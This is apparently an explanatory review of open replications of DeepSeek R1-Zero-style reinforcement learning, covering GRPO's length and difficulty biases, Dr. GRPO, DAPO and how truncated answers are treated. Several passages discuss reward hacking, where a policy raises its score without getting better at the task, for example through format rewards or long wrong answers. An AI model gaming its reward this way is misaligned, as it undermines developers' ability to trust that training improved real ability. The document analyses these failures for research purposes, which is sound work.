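# Exploits and training failures reported in open replications of reasoning-model reinforcement learning

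## What did the open projects train, and what counts as an exploit in their reports?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model by using a program, called a verifier, to check each answer and assign a reward based on the result. The verifier compares the final answer to a math problem with a stored one, and it runs tests on code. The method became widely known in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which had learned to solve competition math problems through this kind of training alone. DeepSeek published the model and an outline of the training method but withheld the training data and, at first, many of the settings. Academic groups and companies then tried to reproduce the result openly, and many reported the problems they encountered.

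### The R1-Zero recipe

Large language models are usually trained in three stages. Pretraining on a huge body of text produces a base model, which continues a passage well but answers questions unreliably. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate example answers. Finally, reinforcement learning trains it to produce outputs that score well, usually according to a reward model, a second neural network trained on human preferences.

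DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, skipped the middle stage and used no reward model. The team applied reinforcement learning directly to its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, on the hypothesis that reasoning patterns defined by humans would limit what the model could find for itself. The team used a fixed prompt to instruct the model to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. During training, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer.

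DeepSeek's description of the reward is slightly inconsistent. The introduction describes it as correctness alone, but the section on reward design gives two equally weighted terms: an accuracy reward for a right answer and a format reward for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. The team avoided a neural reward model because it had observed that such models are prone to reward hacking in large-scale training, meaning that the policy learns to raise its score without getting better at the task. A rule that compares two numbers is much harder to exploit in this way. But the format term rewards something other than a right answer, and the open projects disagreed about whether to keep it.

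### One rollout step of GRPO

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* by Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024). The model being trained is called the policy, a probability distribution over the responses it might give. Each training cycle, called a rollout step, samples responses from the policy and then updates it.

At the start of a step the trainer freezes a copy of the policy and draws a group of *G* responses to each question from it. R1-Zero used groups of 16. The verifier gives response *i* a reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, and GRPO converts the rewards into advantages by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

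$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token (word fragment) in a response is assigned that response's advantage. Training makes the tokens more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

If two responses in a group of eight are correct and earn 1, while the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25. The population standard deviation, which divides by the full group size, is √(2 × 6)/8, or about 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.732, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 = −0.577. The eight advantages sum to zero. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation, with seven in the denominator, would give +1.620 and −0.540.) Giving wrong answers −1 instead of 0, as some projects do, produces the same advantages, because subtracting the mean removes any shift in the rewards and dividing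 by the standard deviation removes any change of scale.

After division by the group's standard deviation, each correct response gets an advantage of √((*G* − *k*)/*k*), where *k* is the number of correct responses out of *G*. A single success among eight gets +2.646, the largest advantage possible in a group of eight with right-or-wrong rewards. This is useful when the success is real, but a wrong answer gets the same advantage if it is the only response the verifier accepts.

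Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, showed that, leaving aside clipping, the KL penalty and the division by length (all explained below), the update from one question equals the group's standard deviation times a contrast between its correct and incorrect responses. An even split therefore gives the largest update, and a group with all answers right or all wrong gives none. Using a set of 215,608 problems with known solve rates, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would give no update. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, object to dividing by the standard deviation because it gives extra weight to questions that are nearly always or almost never solved. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this division, so the advantages in the worked group would be +0.75 and −0.25.

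Once it has the advantages, the trainer adjusts the policy to increase this quantity, averaged over questions:

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{G\,|o_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big]$$

The sums run over the responses *i* in the group and the tokens *t* in each response. Here |*o<sub>i</sub>*| is the length of response *i* in tokens, and *ρ* is the probability that the current policy gives a token divided by the probability that the frozen copy gave it. Every ratio starts at exactly 1, so clipping has no effect on the first gradient update after sampling. The ratio drifts as updates accumulate, and clipping keeps it from drifting far based on one batch of samples. With *ε* at 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once its probability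 has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. Clipping starts to take effect when the trainer makes several updates per rollout step. *DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a project led from ByteDance, made 16.

Yu and colleagues describe 0.2 as the default clip range, *ε*, in most algorithms. *DeepSeek-R1* gives *ε* as 10 for R1's first reinforcement learning stage, which lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before the clip acts. DeepSeek warned that a low value cuts off the gradient for many tokens and that a high one may make training unstable. A project that copied the algorithm but kept the default of 0.2 was therefore training with a much tighter clip than DeepSeek used in that stage.

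The last term is the KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a fixed earlier copy of itself, the reference policy. The coefficient *β* sets the penalty's strength. It was 0.04 in the original GRPO work and 0.001 for R1-Zero, where DeepSeek also replaced the reference policy with the latest model every 400 steps. Many replications set *β* to zero. Liu and colleagues explain that in ordinary post-training the penalty keeps the policy near the text the learned reward model has seen, where that model is accurate, but a rule that checks answers isn't limited to such a region. Yu and colleagues also dropped the term, arguing that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point. The training objectives in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omit it too.

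The published formulas also differ in whether they divide by response length, |*o<sub>i</sub>*|. The 2024 GRPO objective includes this division. The version in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a unit and omits it, so the formula alone is not enough to tell how DeepSeek's code weighted long responses. Most open projects used code that included the division.

### The projects

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) surveys the first wave of replications. The entries below for TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zero, Open-Reasoner-Zero, DeepScaleR and the preview release of Skywork-OR1 come from its comparison. Qwen2.5 is a family of open models from Alibaba, and a number followed by B gives a model's size in billions of parameters.

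| Project | Starting model | Kind of start | Algorithm | Reward terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero (for comparison) | DeepSeek-V3-Base | Base | GRPO | Accuracy, format |
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5-3B | Base | PPO | Accuracy, format |
| SimpleRL-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | PPO | Accuracy, format |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Ten models, including Qwen2.5, Llama and Mistral | Base | GRPO | Accuracy |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | Base | PPO | Accuracy |
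| DAPO | Qwen2.5-32B | Base | DAPO (modified GRPO) | Accuracy, length penalty |
| Oat-Zero | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | Dr. GRPO | Accuracy |
| DeepScaleR | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled | GRPO | Accuracy, format |
| Skywork-OR1 (32B preview) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | GRPO | Accuracy, format |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning (NVIDIA) | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Distilled | GRPO with changes from DAPO | Verifiers for several kinds of task |

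Three of these projects used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older method from which GRPO descends. PPO trains a second network, the value model, to predict the reward that a partly written response will eventually earn, and derives the advantages from those predictions. GRPO replaces the value model with the group average, which saves a lot of memory. Both methods use the clipped ratio, but a fault in a PPO run can also come from the value model.

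The column for the type of starting model matters most for later disputes. DeepScaleR, Skywork-OR1 and Nemotron-Research-Reasoning began from distilled reasoning models, which DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning smaller Qwen models on full reasoning written by a stronger model. These models already produced long chains of reasoning before the open projects trained them. In the results that Zhang and colleagues collected, DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model scores 28.9% on AIME 2024, and DeepScaleR, trained from it, scores 43.1%. For the 32B pair, the scores are 72.6% and 79.7%. These gains improved an existing skill, whereas Yu and colleagues started from a base model and went from near 0% to 50%. A model with a distilled start may have inherited its long answers or habits of self-checking, so their presence alone doesn't show that reinforcement learning produced them.

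Models called "base" also differ in how readily they answer questions. Liu and colleagues gave several base models 500 mathematics questions with no prompt template and counted how often each model answered instead of continuing the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base had the lowest rate, which makes it nearly a pure base model. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained the Qwen models on joined question-and-answer text, which would make them behave as if they had already been fine-tuned. They had no access to the pretraining data, but the prompting results fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% across five mathematics benchmarks with no template and 7.9% with the R1 template.

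Reported gains therefore depend on the template used to measure the starting score. When Liu and colleagues trained that 1.5B model, it reached about 40% whichever template they used, provided the question set was suitable. The gain is around 32 points from the starting score with the R1 template, but around 7 from the score with the bare question. They interpret this as the template destroying ability the model already had and reinforcement learning then rebuilding it. Some of the gain may likewise be recovered ability in any replication that starts from Qwen2.5 and quotes a low initial score.

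DeepSeek's base model has a smaller problem of the same sort. The company acknowledged that its web-crawled pretraining data contained many answers written by OpenAI models, but says it did not add them on purpose.

### Three kinds of fault

A reward exploit is behaviour that earns reward without doing the task better. Format rewards are the simplest example. Suppose that all eight responses to a hard question are wrong, but two earn one point for using the required tags. The advantages are the same as in the worked group above, +1.732 for those two and −0.577 for the other six. With an accuracy reward alone, this group would have produced no update. Zhang and colleagues note that format rewards can encourage reward hacking for this sort of reason, and that Open-Reasoner-Zero's models learned the desired format quickly with a good prompt and no format reward.

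In a loss artefact, the reward is correct but the training loss turns it into updates in a flawed way. The best-known example is length bias, which comes from dividing by the answer's length, |*o<sub>i</sub>*|. Two wrong answers to the same question both earn 0 and both get an advantage of −0.577. If one has 500 tokens and the other 5,000, the division makes the push against each token of the longer answer ten times weaker. The policy's wrong answers therefore tend to get longer, though no reward term favours length. Liu and colleagues call this an "optimization bias", and a perfect verifier would not remove it.

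Training can collapse even without a flawed reward or a skewed loss weighting, if the optimisation reaches a state from which it learns little. Yu and colleagues saw entropy collapse in their first runs with plain GRPO. The policy quickly lost its randomness, and for some questions the sampled responses became nearly identical. Such responses tend to be all right or all wrong, which gives every response in the group zero advantage. Their plain GRPO run reached 30% on AIME 2024, against 47% for DeepSeek's own run on the same base model. They attributed the 17-point gap to a mixture of entropy collapse, noisy rewards and instability.

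Not all three are "reward hacking", though they can look alike on a training chart. Responses grow longer or stranger while the reward holds steady or rises slowly, and the curve doesn't show which part of the system is responsible. Liu and colleagues found that GRPO's responses kept lengthening after the reward had begun to level off, which could easily be mistaken for a policy exploiting its verifier. Yu and colleagues found that the final training reward often bore little relation to accuracy on held-out problems. They interpreted this as overfitting, which can make reward diverge from ability without any exploit.

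The reports behind these examples use the phrase more narrowly. DeepSeek applies it to learned reward models, as do Yu and colleagues, who call their own problems "entropy collapse" and "reward noise". Zhang and colleagues extend it to format rewards. The narrower usage is better because different problems need different fixes. An exploit calls for a change to the reward or the verifier, while length bias calls for a change to a denominator in the loss. To address entropy collapse, Yu and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit and left the reward unchanged.

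Some faults are hard to classify. Yu and colleagues found that very long samples were often gibberish or repeated words, and that averaging the loss within each response punished this too weakly. Such text looks like an attempt to fool a checker, but they attributed it to the loss weighting. Conversely, a rule that marks every cut-off answer as wrong has a defect, because it also punishes sound reasoning that reached the token limit, but the policy gains nothing from that defect.

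## Did answers get longer because reasoning improved or because the loss favoured length?

As R1-Zero trained, its accuracy and the length of its answers rose together. *DeepSeek-R1* attributed the longer "thinking time" to the model's own adaptation and said the extra length led to new habits, such as reflecting on earlier steps and trying alternative solutions. TinyZero, SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero then also found longer answers alongside higher reward, using different algorithms and code, which made this explanation look well supported.

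Liu and colleagues pointed out that the training loss can produce a similar growth in length by itself. In their experiments, answers still got longer after they removed the part of the loss that favours length, but by less. The extra length under standard GRPO brought no clear gain in accuracy.

### Length bias

GRPO averages the loss over the tokens of each response before averaging over the group. Each token of response *i* therefore has weight *A<sub>i</sub>*/|*o<sub>i</sub>*|, the response's advantage divided by its length, times factors shared by the whole group.

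If exactly half the answers in a group are right, the mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1. Each token in a wrong answer of 100 tokens then has a weight of −0.01, while each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens has a weight of −0.001. The update therefore pushes down the shorter answer's tokens ten times as hard.

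For right answers, dividing by length has the opposite effect. If two right answers in the same group have 100 and 1,000 tokens, their weights per token are +0.01 and +0.001, so training reinforces the shorter one more strongly. The division therefore favours short right answers and long wrong ones, and its effect on average length depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. It has no effect on questions the model never solves, because those groups produce no update.

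A short derivation shows what a trainer is maximising when it divides by length. Write *R* for the reward, *b* for the group's mean reward (held fixed here) and π(*o*) for the probability of a response. The standard policy gradient, which raises expected reward, is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(o)\big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[R]$$

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and nothing divides that sum by its length. Subtracting *b* makes the estimate less noisy without changing its average. Dividing by length and applying the same identity gives

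$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\,\nabla\log\pi(o)\Big]=\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{R-b}{|o|}\Big]$$

The trainer is now maximising (*R* − *b*)/|*o*|, at least on the first update after sampling. With *b* at 0.5, a right answer scores +0.005 at 100 tokens and +0.0005 at 1,000, while a wrong answer scores −0.005 at 100 tokens and −0.0005 at 1,000. Any right answer still scores higher than any wrong one, so accuracy can keep rising under a biased loss. But a model that can't find the right answer scores better if it writes a longer wrong one. Subtracting *b* creates this incentive, though it was harmless in the first formula.

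### Difficulty bias

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which changes the relative size of the updates for different questions. Suppose the model gets one question right in four of eight attempts and another in one of eight. By the identity from Bay and Yearick described in the previous section, the standard deviation sets the size of GRPO's update for each question, 0.5 for the first and 0.331 for the second. Without the division, the sizes are the squares of those numbers, 0.25 and 0.109. The first question's update is therefore 2.3 times the second's without the division and 1.5 times with it.

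Liu and colleagues object to this extra weight on very easy and very hard questions, which they call a difficulty bias. The extra weight is relative, since a question whose sampled answers are half right and half wrong still produces the largest update under GRPO.

Bay and Yearick derived the objective that the division implies for large groups. Without the division, the objective is the average success rate *p*. With it, the objective is the average of 2 arcsin √*p*, whose slope is 1/√(*p*(1 − *p*)). A small improvement on a question that the model solves half the time therefore has a weight of 2, while the same improvement at a 5% or 95% success rate has a weight of about 4.6. On their set of 215,608 problems, questions with solve rates below 10% or above 90% receive 24.7% of the total update with the division, compared with 13.9% without it.

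With groups of eight, the shift is much smaller, from 14.3% to 17.0% in their simulation. When the success rate is near 0% or 100%, the answers in a small group are often all wrong or all right, so the group produces no update under either rule. At a 5% success rate, about 66% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers.

This second bias may not be a fault. Bay and Yearick call the division a modelling choice that puts more pressure on hard questions but departs from raw accuracy. They tested it in a simulation with no language model, which they call a live training run. The simulation represented each of 6,000 questions as one adjustable number that set the probability of a right answer, with starting values drawn from Llama-3.1-8B's solve rates. At each of 150 steps, the program drew eight right-or-wrong outcomes per question and adjusted the number. The hardest quarter of the questions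 reached an average solve rate of 0.99 under GRPO's rule and 0.88 without the division.

Step size may explain part of that gap. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong rewards never exceeds 0.5, so at an equal learning rate, the rule that doesn't divide by the standard deviation takes steps at most half as large. The simulated questions are also independent, whereas a language model that improves on one problem may improve on others. Bay and Yearick leave out the division by length, and their simulated answers have no tokens, so their results don't help explain why answers grew.

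The difficulty bias can't directly favour long answers over short ones to the same question, because it scales every response in a group by the same factor.

### Dr. GRPO

Dr. GRPO drops both the division by the standard deviation and the division by length. Its code instead divides the summed loss by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate. This gives PPO's objective, with the reward minus the group's mean reward as the advantage estimate. Apart from a constant factor, this estimate equals the one in REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, an established method that compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others and gives an unbiased gradient.

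The main comparison of GRPO and Dr. GRPO started from the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model and trained on MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. The reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise, with no term for format or length. Under both losses, answers lengthened as the reward rose. When the reward gains slowed, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO's did not grow in the same way. On the five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were much shorter than GRPO's, without a loss of accuracy.

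Dividing by length can't have caused the early growth, which also occurred without it, but it probably caused the later growth under GRPO. Some doubt remains because the team removed the divisions by length and by standard deviation at the same time. Dividing by the standard deviation affects all answers to a question in the same way, though, so the division by length is the likelier cause.

The second comparison used Llama-3.2-3B, which is weak at mathematics and barely improved with reinforcement learning alone. Dr. GRPO raised the plain model's average score across the five benchmarks from 3.3% to 6.8%. After the team continued pretraining on mathematical text, Dr. GRPO raised the score from 6.0% to 14.8%, and after a further round of pretraining on joined questions and answers, from 0.1% to 20.7%. In this setting, accuracy and length rose together under GRPO, which observers had taken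 as a sign of emerging long reasoning. Dr. GRPO curbed the growth in length. The team warned that someone who saw only the GRPO curves could conclude that long reasoning emerges in Llama models after mathematical pretraining.

Long answers weren't necessary for a good score at this scale either. Liu and colleagues' 1.5B model, trained with Dr. GRPO from Qwen2.5-Math, averaged 42.1% with a limit of 3,000 tokens per answer. DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model averaged 22.0% at that limit and needed 8,000 tokens to reach 41.5%. The comparison shows that models with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of text, but it can't isolate length bias because the two models differ in much more than the loss.

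### The same bias in PPO code

Liu and colleagues found that five PPO implementations divide the loss by response length: the code of SimpleRL-Zero and Open-Reasoner-Zero, and three widely used training libraries, TRL, OpenRLHF and verl. PPO's published objective doesn't include this division, so the two projects' longer answers had looked like independent evidence that reasoning was improving.

The mismatch between formula and code is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried it over from pretraining. Pretraining packs text into blocks of fixed length, so averaging the loss over a block always divides by the same number and only helps numerical stability. Responses in reinforcement learning vary in length, so the same averaging changes their relative weights. The fix is one line of code that divides by a constant instead of the response's length.

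At least two of the replications shared a loss that favours long wrong answers, which weakens the case that the replications confirmed DeepSeek's interpretation. Liu and colleagues inspected those projects' code but did not retrain their models with the corrected loss, so they have not shown that the loss caused all the growth in their answers' length.

### DAPO's denominator

*DAPO* also objects to averaging within each response, because this gives every response equal weight and makes each token in a long response count for less. The team expected the model to learn too little from good long reasoning and to be penalized too weakly for long gibberish. They reported that the averaging led to an unhealthy rise in both length and entropy (the randomness of the policy).

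Their token-level loss sums over all the tokens in the group and divides once by the group's total token count, *N*:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,\,t}(\cdots),\qquad N=|o_1|+|o_2|+\dots+|o_G|$$

The dots stand for the clipped term from GRPO's objective. If a group has two right answers and two wrong ones, and each pair has one answer of 100 tokens and one of 1,000, the group contains 2,200 tokens. Every token in a right answer gets a weight of +1/2,200 and every token in a wrong answer gets −1/2,200, whatever the length of the answer. The change also strengthens the learning signal from long right answers, which GRPO had weakened, so an unbiased loss does not necessarily make a model's answers short.

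The token-level loss raised the team's score on AIME 2024 from 41% to 42%, the smallest gain among the five changes they added in turn. They valued it more for steadier training and healthier growth in answer length. The run already had a penalty for answers near the token limit, which also restrained length, so the one-point gain may understate the effect of the token-level loss in a run without that penalty.

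DAPO still divides by the standard deviation, so the difficulty bias remains. Its published formula also gives each token less weight when a question draws longer answers. If the answers to one question total 160,000 tokens and the answers to another total 16,000, each token in the first group has a tenth of the weight of a token in the second. Code that divided by the total number of tokens in the batch would remove this imbalance within the batch.

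| Loss | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Divides the token losses by | Push per token on equally wrong answers of 100 and 1,000 tokens | Imbalance left between questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | Length of the response | 10 to 1 | Difficulty bias, and weaker updates per token where answers are long |
| PPO in the five codebases | No | Length of the response | 10 to 1 | Weaker updates per token where answers are long |
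| DAPO | Yes | Total tokens in the group | Equal | Difficulty bias, and weaker updates per token where answers are long |
| Dr. GRPO | No | A constant | Equal | None, if the goal is the average success rate |

The last entry depends on the goal. Dr. GRPO still makes small updates on very hard questions, because one more right answer in a group of failures is weak evidence about how to raise the average success rate. A project that wants to give hard questions more weight may prefer to keep dividing by the standard deviation and change only the length denominator, as DAPO did.

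### Training on only right or only wrong answers

Length bias makes a testable prediction. Training only on wrong answers should lengthen responses, and training only on right answers should not.

*RL in Name Only?* (Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with a simpler procedure that raises the probability of the model's right answers and lowers the probability of its wrong ones, with equal weight on each. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Under GRPO, right answers lengthened slightly, while wrong answers first shortened and then grew substantially. The simpler procedure produced the same pattern when it used both right and wrong answers, but lengths stayed roughly constant when it used only right ones.

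They concluded that wrong answers cause most of the growth, which fits the prediction. They blamed the loss for spreading one advantage evenly over every token and for scaling that advantage by answer length. Dr. GRPO keeps the even spreading but removes the scaling, and its answers did not keep growing as GRPO's did, so the scaling seems to matter more.

The remedy of leaving out wrong answers can reduce accuracy. On Countdown, the 1.5B model solved 71.4% of test puzzles after GRPO but only 53.6% after training on right answers alone. A 0.5B model did better with right answers alone, solving 44.0% against 37.7%. Both models scored zero on Countdown after training on wrong answers alone, though this worked about as well as the other methods on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems.

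The experiment compared runs with and without wrong answers, so it can't separate the effect of dividing by length from the other effects of pushing wrong answers down. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test because it ran this comparison both with and without the length bias.

They started from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B and 7B models. At each step they computed advantages for the whole group as usual, then discarded either the right or the wrong answers before the update. Training capped answers at 8,192 tokens. They then tested the models twice, once with a limit of 32,768 tokens and once with 8,192. A model that relies on long answers loses more accuracy under the tighter limit, so the drop serves as an indirect measure of length. Mu and colleagues repeated the 1.5B experiment with the unbiased loss from Liu and colleagues. These are the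 results on AIME 2024, averaged over many test runs:

| Loss | Answers used in training | Accuracy, 32,768-token limit | Accuracy, 8,192-token limit | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Wrong only | 34.95% | 29.69% | 5.26 |
| GRPO | Right only | 34.01% | 30.26% | 3.75 |
| Length bias removed | Wrong only | 33.18% | 28.28% | 4.90 |
| Length bias removed | Right only | 33.65% | 29.95% | 3.70 |

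Under GRPO, the model trained on wrong answers loses 1.5 points more than the model trained on right answers. With the bias removed, it still loses 1.2 points more. On AMC 2023, another competition set, removing the bias narrows the gap from about 2.4 points to 1.7. If the drop is a fair measure of length, something other than the division causes most of the extra reliance on long answers.

Answers may have grown longer because training made the end-of-response token less likely, though neither team tested this. Every update on a finished wrong answer lowers the probability of its tokens, including the end token. A model trained only on wrong answers is repeatedly trained not to stop where it did, with no right answers to counteract this. That would lengthen responses under any of the losses in the earlier table.

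Mu and colleagues interpret the drops differently. They think training on right answers helps a model fit its training conditions, including the 8,192-token cap. Their data also limit how far the prediction about wrong answers holds. The untrained 1.5B model lost 9.58 points under the tighter limit, more than any trained version. Even training on wrong answers alone made the model less dependent on long responses, probably because answers that hit the training cap counted as failures. Training can shorten a distilled model's answers because they start out long, unlike a base model's.

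Wrong answers were also useful for training. The 1.5B model trained only on wrong answers scored 34.95%, close to the 36.35% it reached with ordinary GRPO. The 7B model trained only on right answers fell from 55.31% to 49.17%. These results are a good reason to fix the denominator and keep wrong answers in training.

### Self-reflection before training

DeepSeek also based its interpretation of the longer answers on their content. It reported an "aha moment" in R1-Zero's training, when the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the model's reflections, and took this as evidence of a new way of reasoning. Liu and colleagues asked whether base models already reflected in this way.

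Researchers gave 500 MATH questions to several base models and sampled eight answers per question at each of ten temperature settings, which control how random the sampling is, for a total of 40,000 answers per model. To find self-reflection, they searched the answers for 15 phrases such as "recheck" and "think again", and asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether an answer really reconsidered its own work. They combined the two methods because each could catch mistakes the other made. Nearly all the base models already showed self-reflection, including DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero. One of that model's answers breaks off with "Wait, I'm overthinking" and starts the problem again.

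Liu and colleagues left "wait" off their list because it often appears where there is no reflection. DeepSeek tracked the word inside passages of reflection, which should be more reliable, but a jump in its frequency is still weak evidence that a new ability appeared at that point.

The DAPO team reported that their Qwen2.5-32B model showed virtually no checking of earlier steps in early training and began to reflect and backtrack later. This is compatible with Liu and colleagues' account, because they counted a question if even one of eight answers contained self-reflection, so a base model could pass their test while rarely reflecting. The DAPO team gave example answers but no count, and Liu and colleagues did not test the 32B model. Reinforcement learning probably made an existing but rare behaviour common.

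More frequent reflection didn't reliably improve answers. Liu and colleagues chose questions on which R1-Zero reflected at least once in eight attempts, then sampled 100 answers to each. On nearly half the questions, answers with reflection were no more accurate than those without it. They noted that reflection might still have helped during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

### What the evidence implies for R1-Zero

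The open runs are stronger evidence of length bias in the replications' code than in DeepSeek's. The formula in *DeepSeek-R1* doesn't divide by length, so if DeepSeek's code matched the formula, R1-Zero had no such bias.

Liu and colleagues' measurements of R1-Zero fit that possibility. On the 500 MATH questions, the average length of right answers grew about eightfold, from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and so did that of wrong answers, from 1,039 to 8,206. Wrong answers were roughly 1.7 times as long as right ones before and after training, whereas length bias alone should widen that ratio. The comparison is rough because R1-Zero solved most of the questions the base model had failed, so its remaining wrong answers probably came from harder questions that need more work. The averages also leave out answers cut off by the token limit.

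There is also a direct sign that a higher length limit helped R1-Zero. At step 8,200 of 10,400, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and performance jumped. Padding from a skewed loss would explain the longer answers but not the better performance.

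## What happened when answers ran into the token limit?

Most open projects lacked the compute for R1-Zero's final limit of 65,536 tokens per answer, because the longest answers in a batch take up most of the sampling time. Their limits ranged from about 3,000 to 32,000 tokens. When an answer reaches the limit, the trainer cuts it off (truncation), and the verifier scores text that usually contains no final answer.

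### Why truncation distorts the reward

The reward in *DAPO* is +1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. A truncated answer therefore scores −1, the same as a finished wrong answer, even if its reasoning was sound and the result was a few lines away. The DAPO team called this reward noise and warned that it could confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid.

Suppose that, in a group of eight answers to one question, six finish and are correct, and the other two reason soundly but run out of tokens. GRPO's formula gives each of the six an advantage of +0.577 and each of the two −1.732. The model made no mathematical mistakes, so the update can only train it to finish sooner.

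The penalty for truncation is undeserved more often when the limit is short for the task. Lian (2025), in *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, tested a 950-million-parameter reasoning model from Meta on 500 competition problems. It scored 52.2% with a 2,500-token limit and 73.4% with 16,000 tokens, so about a fifth of its answers failed at the short limit for lack of room. Other evidence suggests that many truncated answers would have been wrong anyway. Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, found that wrong answers from DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model on AIME 2024 averaged 52,629 characters, while right ones averaged 21,859.

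According to the *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), about 40% of a 7B mathematics model's answers hit an 8K-token limit in the initial steps of training, so its training accuracy could not have exceeded about 60% then. Over the first 100 steps, accuracy rose mostly because fewer answers hit the limit. Accuracy among finished answers started to improve only after that.

Something similar probably happened in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), which trained Qwen3-4B, a later Alibaba model, with an 8,192-token limit. The model's average reward rose from about 0.45 to 0.65 in the first 100 steps, while its answers shortened from about 6,500 tokens to 4,500 and then levelled off. The reward had no length term, so the limit itself may have pushed the model toward shorter answers. In *PAEC* (2026), a 3,072-token limit cut off about a tenth of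 one run's answers at first and fewer later, which the researchers interpreted as the policy adapting to the limit.

### Masking truncated answers

The DAPO team's first remedy, overlong filtering, sets the loss of every truncated answer to zero so that the answer doesn't affect the policy update. Training became much steadier, and the AIME 2024 score rose from 30% to 36%.

The mask can be applied before or after the advantages are calculated. In the group of eight above, masking afterwards stops the two truncated answers from being penalized but leaves the six finished ones with an advantage of +0.577, so the policy still learns to prefer shorter solutions. Masking beforehand leaves only the six finished answers in the group. They all have the same reward, so their advantages are zero and the question produces no update.

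The Skywork team compared several masks on DeepSeek's distilled 7B model. With "Adv-Mask-Before", accuracy among finished answers kept rising. This measure can be misleading because it also rises if the model's attempts at the hardest problems run past the limit and are excluded.

Masking truncated answers also removes a useful pressure against very long ones. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for coding models, masking more of the truncated answers made length grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Length grew comparably whether 30% or all of them were masked. Performance rose quickly and then declined under heavy masking, while under lighter masking it peaked later but higher. The most stable version masked a truncated answer only if the verifier had not marked it wrong and it did not repeat itself.

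Two further experiments found the same effect on length. *Part I* (2025), a study of common training tricks, found that with a 20,000-token limit, models trained with overlong filtering tended to write longer answers than models trained without it. The filter improved accuracy and clarity on short and medium-length tasks but did little for tasks that need very long reasoning. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) tested an existing method that samples 16 answers and trains on only the eight shortest. The method is meant to shorten answers, but they grew longer over training on both a base model and a distilled one. The researchers suspect that the method also discarded long wrong answers, which could have taught the policy not to ramble.

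A project may want to filter out truncated answers early in training but not later. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes another NVIDIA model, trained on mathematics in several stages. Filtering generally made that training more stable, but in the last stage the team got better results by giving truncated answers a negative reward. This raised all four reported scores by 1.2 to 2.9 points when answers were limited to 32K tokens at test time. The team attributes the gains to the model becoming more concise and so finishing more answers within the limit. By that stage, most truncated answers may also have been failures rather than sound work cut short, which would make the penalty more accurate.

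### The soft overlong penalty

The DAPO team's second remedy adds a penalty that grows gradually as an answer approaches the limit. Let |*y*| be the answer's length, *L*<sub>max</sub> the maximum and *L*<sub>cache</sub> the width of the penalty interval below it:

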